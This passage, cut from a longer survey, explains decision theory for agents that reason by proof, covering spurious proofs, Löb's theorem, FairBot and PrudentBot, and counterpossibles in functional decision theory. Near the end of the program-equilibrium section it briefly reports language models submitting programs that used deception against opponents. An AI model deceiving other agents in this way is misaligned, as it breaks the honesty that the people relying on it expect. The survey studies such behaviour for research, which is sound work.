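The procedure checks whether any policy provably leads to the best outcome, then the second best, and so on, and returns the first policy for which a proof exists. No real computer could run it, because it would have to determine when no proof of any length exists. Soares and Fallenstein therefore assume a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. They offer the procedure as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical method.

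### Finding a twin without a graph

In the twin dilemma, the world program contains two programs that play each other:

```
A():  return UDT(E, A)
B():  return UDT(E, A)
E():  return A's payoff when A plays A() and B plays B()
```

A() and B() carry out the same instruction, so there is a short proof that A() = B(), even though nothing in E() marks B() as a copy. Therefore, E() is 2 if A() cooperates and 1 if A() defects.

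The procedure first looks for a policy that provably yields 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Suppose there were a proof of "if A() defects, then E() = 3". PA also proves that E() = 1 if A() defects, so together the two proofs would show that A() doesn't defect. But A() would defect on finding the first proof, so PA would have proved something false. The same reasoning rules out a proof that cooperating yields 3. So as long as PA proves only truths, the search for 3 fails. The procedure then looks for a policy that provably yields 2, finds that cooperating does, and cooperates. B() does the same.

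The twin's code could look different, as long as PA can prove that its output matches A()'s. However, there may be no proof that some programs always agree, even when they do.

Proofs can also handle predictors without special treatment. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) writes Newcomb's problem as a program that runs A() once to fill the opaque box and again to work out the payoff. That program's code is enough to prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking two yields $1,000, without analyzing A(). Soares and Fallenstein's procedure also does not pay in retro blackmail, because the researcher's forecast is another calculation of A()'s output.

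The method doesn't help where proofs are unavailable. In a world with chance events, a policy may not guarantee any particular outcome. PA may also be too weak if other agents are searching for proofs about what A() will do.

### Proofs about choices that never happen

In arithmetic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. A proof that P is false therefore gives a proof of "if P, then Q" for any Q. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the danger with an agent whose whole program is "output Low". It could in principle output High, Med or Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this agent doesn't output Med, so it also proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it names Med as the agent's best policy.

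The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself because, as in the twin dilemma, a proof that it won't choose some policy would lead it to choose that policy. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition that identifies the best option for any agent, and this one fails for an agent whose choice is easy to prove. They also ask what it would mean for such a program to "choose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

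An agent that reasons about itself can still go wrong if it searches in a different way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money:

```
A():  search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y"
      if the search finds one with x greater than y, return 5
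      otherwise, return 10
U():  return A()
```

U() is the world program, and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the $5 bill, although one would expect it to find no proof that favours the $5 and to take the $10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose we can prove that if a statement P is provable, then P is true. Löb's theorem says that we can then prove P itself. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

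If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds harmless for any P. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. If we could prove within PA that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, Löb's theorem would give us a proof of the hypothesis itself.

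The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence S, which is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then it is also provable that S is provable.
2. S says that P follows from its own provability, so P is provable too.
3. We assumed that if P is provable, it is true. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S is provable, then P. But that is S, so we have proved S.
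5. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

To apply the theorem to the two bills, let P be "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0. The first half of P is then true, since U() returns 5. The second half is also true, because A() isn't 10 and so anything follows from "A() = 10". So if P is provable, it is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

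Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 bill is worth nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the $5. More thinking doesn't help, since the proof contains no mistake. The evidential agent who was certain of taking a $1 bill had a similar problem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. It describes how a malicious supplier can mislead an agent that accepts proofs from outside, even if the agent checks every proof.

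### Doing whatever one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which Slepnev built into his agent. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it immediately takes that action. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe".

In the five-and-ten problem, U() provably returns 10 if the agent takes the $10. A proof that U() returns 0 if the agent takes the $10 would therefore imply that the agent doesn't take it. The rule would then make the agent take the $10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent finds only the correct payoffs. The agent never applies the rule, but having it in the code prevents the spurious proofs.

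In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents that lack this rule. They have a halting oracle and know the order in which they check possible payoffs for each action. He proved that their choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff they check for each action. For the two bills, with ties going to the $10, this means the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it checks for the $10 bill is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it checks for the $5 bill.

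| First payoff checked for the $5 bill | First payoff checked for the $10 bill | Bill the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 10 | 5 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The fourth row works only because the smaller bill is worth no more than $5. If it were worth $7, an agent with the same search order would take it instead of the $10. Benson-Tilsen proved that only one kind of search order guarantees the best action whatever the actions turn out to be worth. The agent has to check the highest possible payoff first for every action. If there is no highest payoff, it can first check an imaginary payoff above all the real ones, which amounts to playing chicken.

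Checking high payoffs first works because a spurious proof, which relies on the agent not taking an action, can then only make that action look too good. The agent would take the action, which contradicts the proof. If the agent checks low payoffs first, a spurious proof can make an action look bad, and the agent then avoids it, which makes the proof's premise true. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has this protection because it goes from the best outcome to the worst.

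Benson-Tilsen isn't fully satisfied with the remedy. An agent that plays chicken seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs.

A more direct approach would be to identify the spurious conditionals and ignore them. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested rejecting "if P, then Q" whenever the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by adjusting the axioms to make some proofs longer than others. Such an adjustment would not change the value of a $10 bill. Playing chicken lets an agent choose well without defining the difference between a spurious conditional and a useful one.

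### The better predictor gets less

An agent can also prove the right things about its options and still get a disappointing result. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, but the human has only heard that UDT is very good at predicting people. He reasons that the agent will foresee whatever he writes and adapt to it, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this, proves that $1 is the most it can get, and writes 1.

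Soares and Fallenstein are uncomfortable that better prediction can leave an agent worse off. But against a human who writes 9, the agent has no better reply than writing 1. That would plainly be the right choice if the human were a rock with 9 painted on it.

The human differs from the rock because his number depends on what he believes about agents of this kind. If he had heard that they always insist on half, he would probably have written 5. The proof search misses this dependence because he never works out what A() outputs. He relies on a general impression of UDT and writes 9 whichever number A() writes. To get a better share, an agent would have to work out how its way of choosing had shaped that impression, and proving the conditional "if A() = 5, then E() = 0" doesn't show this.

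### Programs that read each other

Logical links between different programs are harder to handle than links between copies. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one commenter calls the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma trivial for Slepnev's agent, the case where the programs differ "moderately difficult", and the case where the payoffs differ "very difficult". When both players search for proofs, both may be unable to prove what the other will do, because each would first have to establish which proofs the other's search will fail to find.

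Economists and computer scientists had already studied contests like Tennenholtz's, in which players submit programs that read each other's code. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program form such an equilibrium, but it is fragile because the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

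Running the opponent's program avoids this fragility, but if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. One solution is for a program to cooperate immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise run its opponent and copy the result. Each simulation then has some chance of ending the chain by cooperating, so the process eventually stops with cooperation. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes this program, called εGroundedFairBot, among several that form cooperative equilibria.

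Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, use proofs instead of simulation. Their simplest program is FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. FairBot also cooperates with itself, which is less obvious. Each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is told to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without a hint, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

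Both programs cooperate, as Slepnev first proved in an unpublished draft. They don't need to be identical, and different people may have written them. Let P be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and Q be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does, so □Q → P. Likewise, □P → Q. Both facts follow from reading the code.
2. If P and Q are both provable, they are therefore both true: (□P and □Q) → (P and Q).
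3. Anyone with a proof of "P and Q" has a proof of each part: □(P and Q) → (□P and □Q).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(P and Q) → (P and Q).
5. By Löb's theorem, "P and Q" is provable.

Each FairBot finds the proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates. Neither program has to wait for the other to move, as two people might, because the proof depends only on their code and so exists before either one runs.

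The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If each program instead defects when it finds a proof that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same five steps prove that both defect. Löb's theorem alone therefore doesn't lead to cooperation. Two FairBots cooperate because their rule makes cooperation the action that requires a proof.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. If one player submits a program that defects against FairBot, no sound proof can show that it cooperates, so FairBot defects too and the player gets 1. A program that cooperates with FairBot gets at most 2, which FairBot already gets. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives this equilibrium from Löb's theorem. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium. No player can get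 more than 1 against such a program.

### Telling a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake, and they give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against a virus that "cooperates" whatever she does, and nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by going out and infecting her friends. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

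Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to recognise FairBot, which defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires PA's consistency, which PA can't prove.

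The table shows the payoff to the program in each row, using the payoffs from the twin dilemma. Barasz and colleagues call Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues study modal agents, whose actions depend only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. They prove that no such agent can do as well as PrudentBot without checking how its opponent acts towards DefectBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts towards the agent itself. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. The agent therefore cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must treat them alike.

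A proof that the opponent will cooperate therefore doesn't show whether its cooperation depends on the agent's own. PrudentBot gets evidence about this by checking how the opponent treats another program, but that evidence isn't conclusive. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore rewards cooperation with a program that always defects, which any sensible program would avoid.

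A program could also try to prove the dependence directly. CIMCIC, another program in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Two copies of it cooperate, by the same Löbian argument. But "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is trivially provable when the opponent is CooperateBot, so CIMCIC cooperates with it just as FairBot does. An implication holds whenever its second half is true, so proving it doesn't establish that the opponent's action really depends on CIMCIC's.

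No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except a chosen one. Barasz and colleagues found further obstacles even among modal agents. For example, some opponents cooperate only after reasoning in systems too strong for a given agent to follow. They also note that programs like FairBot don't determine which outcome to choose in games with several cooperative outcomes. In the number game, 9 and 1, 5 and 5, and 1 and 9 all use up the full ten dollars, so the players still have to agree on a division.

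### Proofs of limited length

Barasz and colleagues proved their results for agents that can consider proofs of any length, and noted that versions with limited searches should behave the same way. Critch worked out the limited case in detail, using a FairBot that looks only for proofs with fewer than k characters. Two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough, but if k is too small, the search finds nothing and the program defects.

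Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length. The original theorem isn't enough here, because the proof it guarantees might be too long for the program to find. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "the FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose PA proves, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, PA also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

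The result also holds for programs other than copies of FairBot. Critch considers any program that cooperates whenever it can find a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, where the length limit grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and the encoding of proofs meets certain conditions. They can be written in different languages and do different things when they find no proof.

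Critch concludes that causal decision theory isn't an adequate framework for programs that read each other's code. A program benefits from cooperating because its opponent has already read its code and predicted its output, so the act of cooperating causes no further benefit. But a causal decision theorist can still choose to submit FairBot, just as she would rewrite herself before being copied. The dispute arises only if the program, once running, has to decide whether to carry out its last step.

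Even with limited searches, these results are far from ordinary life. Barasz and colleagues ask whether the results show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". The programs may need impractically long computations. They also exchange their code with perfect reliability, which only slightly resembles how people read one another.

Language models offer a less formal way for programs to respond to each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and classify strategies written as programs. They also had models write and submit programs, both in pairs and in evolving populations. The models reached approximate program equilibria, with some programs cooperating, some maximising their own payoffs and some using deception. A model that judges its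 opponent by reading its code has no guarantee against being deceived, whereas a FairBot with sound axioms is safe because it cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will cooperate.

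## What does it mean to suppose that an algorithm gives a different output?

If the twins' shared algorithm f outputs "defect", a functional decision theorist evaluating cooperation has to suppose that f outputs "cooperate" on the same input, which is mathematically impossible. Lewis's small miracles break only the laws of nature, which could have been different, but no change in the laws or the past would change what a function outputs. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning and regard this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

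### When every answer is true

The usual account of "if A were true, B would be true" goes back to Stalnaker and Lewis. On this account, the statement is true if, among the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in all the ones most like ours. For example, imagine that nobody strikes a dry match in a room containing oxygen. In the worlds most like ours where someone does strike it, the match is still dry and the room still contains oxygen, so the match lights. The statement "if someone had struck the match, it would have lit" is therefore true.

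If A is impossible, there are no worlds where A is true, so there can be no exceptions to B. The statement is then true whatever B says, just as every claim was true after an intervention with no solution. All of these come out true for the functional decision theorist:

- If f output "cooperate", she would get 2.
- If f output "cooperate", she would get 0.
- If f output "cooperate", she would get a million.

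The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" sounds right, and "he would have eliminated world hunger" sounds wrong, but the usual account makes both trivially true because squaring the circle is impossible. Philosophers called vacuists accept this result. Timothy Williamson, for example, thinks we judge such statements by a rule of thumb that usually works but fails for impossible suppositions. Even if vacuists are right about English, an agent needs to tell her options apart, and she can't do that with statements that are all trivially true.

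Mathematicians suppose impossible things whenever they prove something by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and draw out the consequences until they reach an absurdity. Schwarz points out that they accept everything that follows from the supposition, including the absurdity. A functional decision theorist who reasoned in this way could conclude anything at all, even that the opaque box would contain a round square. (Spurious proofs mislead proof-searching agents for a similar reason.)

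### Three ways to get different answers

Nonvacuists hold that some counterpossibles are false. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (24th Amsterdam Colloquium) groups their accounts into three families.

One family of approaches adds impossible worlds to the usual account of counterfactuals. An impossible world can be just a set of sentences that need not be consistent. The counterpossible "if A were true, B would be true" is then true if B holds in the closest worlds where A does, possible or not. The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds are close. The web essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to imagine that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. If ordinary algebra still applies, one can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 isn't equal to itself, and soon that no number is. If addition goes wrong only for this pair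 of numbers, the rest of arithmetic survives. Similarly, there is an impossible world where f outputs "cooperate" and both twins follow it, and another where f outputs "cooperate" and one twin defects anyway. A functional decision theorist needs the first to be closer, but defining worlds as sets of sentences doesn't determine which is closer.

Another family of proposals, which includes FDT, extends causal graphs with nodes for facts that couldn't have been otherwise. Intervening on such a node doesn't change the axioms of arithmetic, because they aren't downstream of it, and the agent never combines them with her supposition to derive a contradiction. But she needs to know which nodes depend on which. Schwarz asks how supposing that an algorithm gives a different output in one case affects its outputs in other cases. Suppose that an algorithm f defects against twins and also accepts a certain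 medical treatment. If it had cooperated with twins, would it still have accepted the treatment? If not, FDT could recommend cooperating because the agent would then refuse the treatment, which would be good for her health.

The third family, which Kocurek has helped to develop, explains counterpossibles as shifts in the meaning of words. Someone who says "if Pluto were a planet, there would be nine planets" can imagine using the word "planet" more broadly, without imagining any change in the solar system. In the same way, we can read "if f output 'cooperate'" by letting "f" stand for another function that does output "cooperate", so that the words describe something possible.

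### Which algorithm is "her algorithm"?

Functional decision theorists may not need counterpossibles. "The number on the Paris display could have been 7337" is true if it means that the display could have shown 7337, but false if it means that the number actually on the display, 7336, could have been 7337. Kocurek finds the same ambiguity in "her algorithm", which can mean whichever algorithm an agent has (the *de dicto* reading) or the particular function f that she in fact has (the *de re* reading). On the *de dicto* reading, "her algorithm outputs 'cooperate'" is possible even if f outputs "defect", because she could have had a different algorithm.

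Schwarz had already asked why functional decision theorists don't just suppose that the agent is the kind of person who chooses a given option. Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks this supposition is arguably enough to produce the verdicts that FDT's supporters want. The agent still takes one box in Newcomb's problem, smokes despite the lesion and stays in Damascus. The *de dicto* reading also suits people, who rarely know what algorithm they use.

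Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, in which an agent asks what would happen if she used a different function to make her decisions. They object that the predictor forecasts the output of her actual function. For the forecast to match her choice, she would have to imagine every predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the substitute, which again requires the impossible supposition. The objection is weaker if she supposes that she had the other function all along, because the predictor would then have studied a different sort of agent and forecast her choice correctly, without anything impossible happening.

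The *de dicto* reading works less well for independent reasoners than for copies. If an agent had had a different algorithm before someone copied her, her copy would have had it too. But an alien on the other side of the universe who happens to share her algorithm would still have it if hers had been different. She can imagine both of them acting differently only by supposing either a coincidence or a different output for the function they share.

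Kocurek shows that the impossible supposition also returns for an agent who satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. With a double bar for "on the supposition that", the condition is:

P(her algorithm is f ‖ her algorithm outputs a) = P(her algorithm is f ‖ f outputs a) = 1

Such an agent is certain that she would still have f whatever it output. So when she supposes that her algorithm outputs "cooperate", she is supposing that f does. Kocurek thinks few people are like this, though someone might be after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A decision theorist might also be so convinced of a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. Such certainty is more plausible for artificial agents with access to their own source code.

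Even for them, knowing the code isn't quite enough, since someone who knows which car she owns can still suppose that she owns a different one. To satisfy the condition, an agent must also hold on to her knowledge of her algorithm while she supposes a different output. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this without saying why. The alien example suggests a reason, since the link between distant reasoners holds only if the shared function stays the same. But the assumption conflicts with a principle Kocurek takes from Daniel Nolan, that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Worlds where the agent has a different algorithm are possible, yet she must instead consider an impossible world where f itself outputs "cooperate".

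### Do the probabilities still add up?

FDT averages payoffs using the probabilities that the agent assigns under her supposition. Schwarz doubts that these still obey the laws of probability. The agent presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because she couldn't calculate anything if she didn't know whether 0 equals 1. But those axioms entail that f doesn't output "cooperate", and she is supposing that it does. She is then certain of the axioms and also certain that something they entail is false, which the laws of probability forbid.

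Kocurek illustrates the worry with the contradiction "A and not A". If it has probability 1, then A and "not A" must each have probability 1, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. But the probability of "not A" must also be 1 minus the probability of A, which is 0. With incoherent probabilities like these, an expected payoff would no longer be an average. If box B were certainly full and also certainly empty, for example, the weights on the payoffs would add up to 2.

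His reply is that the word "not" is doing two jobs. An intuitionist, who rejects part of classical logic, may be less than certain of "A or not A". A theorist who describes her beliefs can respect this and still use classical logic himself, as long as he keeps her "not" apart from his own. Kocurek does this with two sets of symbols. Write "not" for the agent's word and NOT for the theorist's, which always works classically:

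| Claim, supposing "A and not A" | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| not A | 1 |
| A and not A | 1 |
| NOT A | 0 |
| A and NOT A | 0 |

The laws of probability apply to the theorist's words, and these numbers satisfy those laws. The agent can be certain of both A and "not A" because, under the supposition, she no longer means by "not" what the theorist means by it.

This answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't tell the agent which probabilities to use. Kocurek suggests that she explore other interpretations of her words, find those that make the supposition true, and see what else they make true. He grants that the problem of counterpossibles "lingers" in that there is a vast range of interpretations, of which only a few are reasonable in a given context. He also doubts that one ordering of worlds or one graph works for every case. Artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning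 to learn which orderings or graphs bring the best results in typical situations, though he would prefer an account of how an agent should judge such probabilities.

### Knowing a program but not its output

An agent can also take a false mathematical claim seriously because she doesn't know it is false. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They conclude that the difficulty with counterpossibles is technical rather than philosophical.

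*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output when one knows its program. The input may depend on a coin toss that one didn't see, or the program may work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even when one hasn't done the calculation. One has to look to learn how the coin landed, but one can find out about the digit just by thinking. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

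Under standard probability theory, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of an algorithm's output digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a claim must be at least as probable as anything that entails it.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises the probabilities as a slow process proves theorems. They treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. An algorithm like this is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited amount.

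Many good properties follow from this one condition. If digits far along in pi are too hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10 per cent. Before anyone can run a program, it can learn that the program won't output both 0 and 1 on the same input, and make the two probabilities add up to no more than 1. In the limit, its beliefs are fully consistent. Logical induction also offers another answer to Schwarz, because a logical inductor can be sure of the axioms of arithmetic and still unsure what they imply about f. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and has its good properties only in the long run or in the limit.

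An agent who is uncertain about f could try to do without counterpossibles by conditioning on its output:

P(payoff is 2 | f outputs "cooperate") = P(f outputs "cooperate" and payoff is 2) / P(f outputs "cooperate")

This fits a way of reading "if" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dorothy Edgington. Suppose the FBI had narrowed down President Kennedy's possible assassins to Oswald and Jones. "If it hadn't been Oswald, it would have been Jones" is then true as a statement about what the evidence supported, even if nobody else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't. Barbara Vetter argues that counterpossibles are nontrivial only on this reading. Some functional decision theorists hope to define an evidential version of FDT along these lines.

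The market can stay wrong about an option that the agent never takes. Suppose a share in "f cooperates" costs 10 cents and a share in "f cooperates and the payoff is 2" costs 1 cent. These prices imply only a 10 per cent chance that the payoff would be 2 if f cooperated. A trader who knows the chance is higher can buy ten of the cheap shares and sell one of the expensive ones, at no net cost. But if f defects, all the shares are worthless and she makes no profit, even though she was right.

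Traders can correct these prices if they can prove that cooperating implies a payoff of 2. They can then buy the cheaper share and sell the more expensive one for a profit until the prices are equal. But once someone proves that f defects, both shares are worth nothing, and the conditional probability is zero divided by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, which is why their theory requires a graph instead.

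### Building the graph

In *Operationalizing FDT*, posted on the Alignment Forum in March, Hebbar (2026) tries to explain where such a graph comes from and what it means to intervene on it. His first example is Parfit's driver, who rescues the agent only if the agent would pay once they reach the city.

In an ordinary causal graph, everything downstream of an action lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it yet. In a graph with logical arrows, she may already have observed something downstream. Here, the agent is already in the city, which is downstream of her algorithm's output. If she keeps that fact in mind while she intervenes, she has been rescued whatever she supposes, and paying only costs her money, but if she forgets it first, she pays. Anyone defining a logical version of the do operator must therefore choose whether to forget downstream facts, in addition to the usual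 choice of whether to cut the arrows into the node.

| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut incoming arrows** | Refuses to pay the driver | Pays the driver |
| **Keep incoming arrows** | Refuses to pay the driver (this is EDT) | Pays the driver |

An agent who remembers could still pay if she honoured the commitments she would have made earlier, but Hebbar wants a theory that recommends paying without relying on such commitments. He is unsure whether an agent who forgets should also cut the incoming arrows. This choice changes what she does in a logical form of XOR blackmail, where an agent finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She burns the money if she keeps the incoming arrows but not if she cuts them, although burning it has no effect on whether she dies. Hebbar adds that an agent of the kind he recommends might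 never come across such a proof.

He then asks what it means for one logical fact to cause another. His answer relies on conditional independence, the relation that ordinary causal graphs encode. In Altair's example of the two multiplying machines, one machine's third digit stops being evidence about the other's once the onlooker knows the product. This is the pattern one would expect if arrows ran from the product to each machine. Hebbar suggests three ways to find such patterns among logical facts:

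- **A world model.** The agent needs probabilities for combinations of logical facts in order to act at all, and she can check those for independence. If she already knows the facts, she has to forget them first, or return to a time before she knew them. Hebbar has no specific method for this.
- **A logical inductor.** Its prices on an earlier day can serve as the state of ignorance. The day would have to be late enough for the market to have learned that two programs match, and early enough that it hasn't learned what they output.
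- **The shared structure of arguments.** Two facts are dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their two shortest proofs combined. If it takes 1,000 lines to prove what f outputs, proving what a twin outputs as well may take only a few more. Since people are often confident of things they can't prove, Hebbar would use looser arguments in place of proofs.

Comparing arguments works even when the agent knows all the facts, so she doesn't have to pretend to be ignorant. But a reader of the post objected that it can detect only positive dependence. A proof of one fact never makes another fact harder to prove, because one can always prove both by writing out one proof after the other. In ordinary probability, however, one fact can make another less likely.

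The same independences can also fit graphs whose arrows point in different directions. The multiplying machines would show the same pattern if one arrow ran from the first machine to the product and another from the product to the second machine. Hebbar concedes that several graphs can fit the same probabilities and give different results under intervention, but he expects that in a rich enough graph, further patterns will rule out the wrong graphs. His procedure starts with an intuitive guess about the arrows and revises it until the independences match. He says a proper formal version would have to eliminate the guess.

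He admits another cost, which Sleeping Beauty's coupons make clear. Suppose that on waking she favours hypotheses on which there are more awakenings like hers, as many philosophers recommend, and so puts the probability of tails at 2/3. If she also counts the winnings from both linked decisions, a coupon at price x is worth:

⅓ · (−x) + ⅔ · 2(1 − x) = 4/3 − 5x/3

She will pay up to 80p, which is odds of 4 to 1, although on Sunday she would have paid at most about 67p. At 75p she loses 12.5p per experiment on average. She has counted the second awakening twice, once in her probabilities and once in her winnings. Evidential decision theorists have the same problem.

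Hebbar's remedy is for the agent to update only on logical arguments, never on observations. She may then learn the answer to a sum by working it out in her head but not by reading it off a calculator, a distinction he calls "arbitrary and ugly". He also has no clear view of the smoking lesion, and his theory does not by itself recommend paying in a logical version of counterfactual mugging. In that problem, someone asks the agent for a small amount of money because a mathematical fact turned out one way, and would have given her a large amount if it had turned out the other way.

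Hebbar thinks these drawbacks may be acceptable because CDT also has the agent imagine impossible things, and worse ones. Suppose someone runs three exact simulations of a deterministic agent, and each can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two press and loses $1 if exactly one does. A causal decision theorist who expects the others not to press imagines pressing alone and losing $1, so she doesn't press. But three exact simulations can't do different things, so she could never lose the $1. He grants that FDT's hypotheticals are impossible too, and says only that they seem more reasonable to him.

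### Forgetting instead of supposing

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) tries to avoid impossible hypotheticals, such as supposing that f outputs "press" when it doesn't. He would look for another function, f′, that does output "press" and resembles f in other ways, and substitute it for f wherever the world depends on f. With f′ in all three simulations, the agent gets $1,000, and there is no contradiction.

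In some problems only one choice is consistent with what the agent knows. In Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, for example, an agent who sees the million is certain to take one box. Leong's solution is to erase the knowledge of what she will choose, and therefore also of what she sees, and then compare the agents who remain possible. One-boxers see the million and get it, while two-boxers see an empty box and get $1,000.

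In this version, the predictor still has to forecast what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, a situation that can't arise. Leong suggests that the predictor simulates the agent's response to an input that merely describes that situation. A program can process a false description without anything impossible happening.

How much we erase also matters. Suppose that a one-boxer next chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while a two-boxer chooses between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, some two-boxers end up with $1,000 and others with $10,001,000, so taking both boxes has no single payoff. Leong compares whole policies instead, and the best one is to take both boxes and then the $10 million. He treats the five-and-ten problem similarly. An agent who forgets that she maximises money can compare taking the $5 with taking the $10 without proving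 anything about which she will take. On his view, playing chicken with the universe is a trick that lets an agent act as if she had forgotten this.

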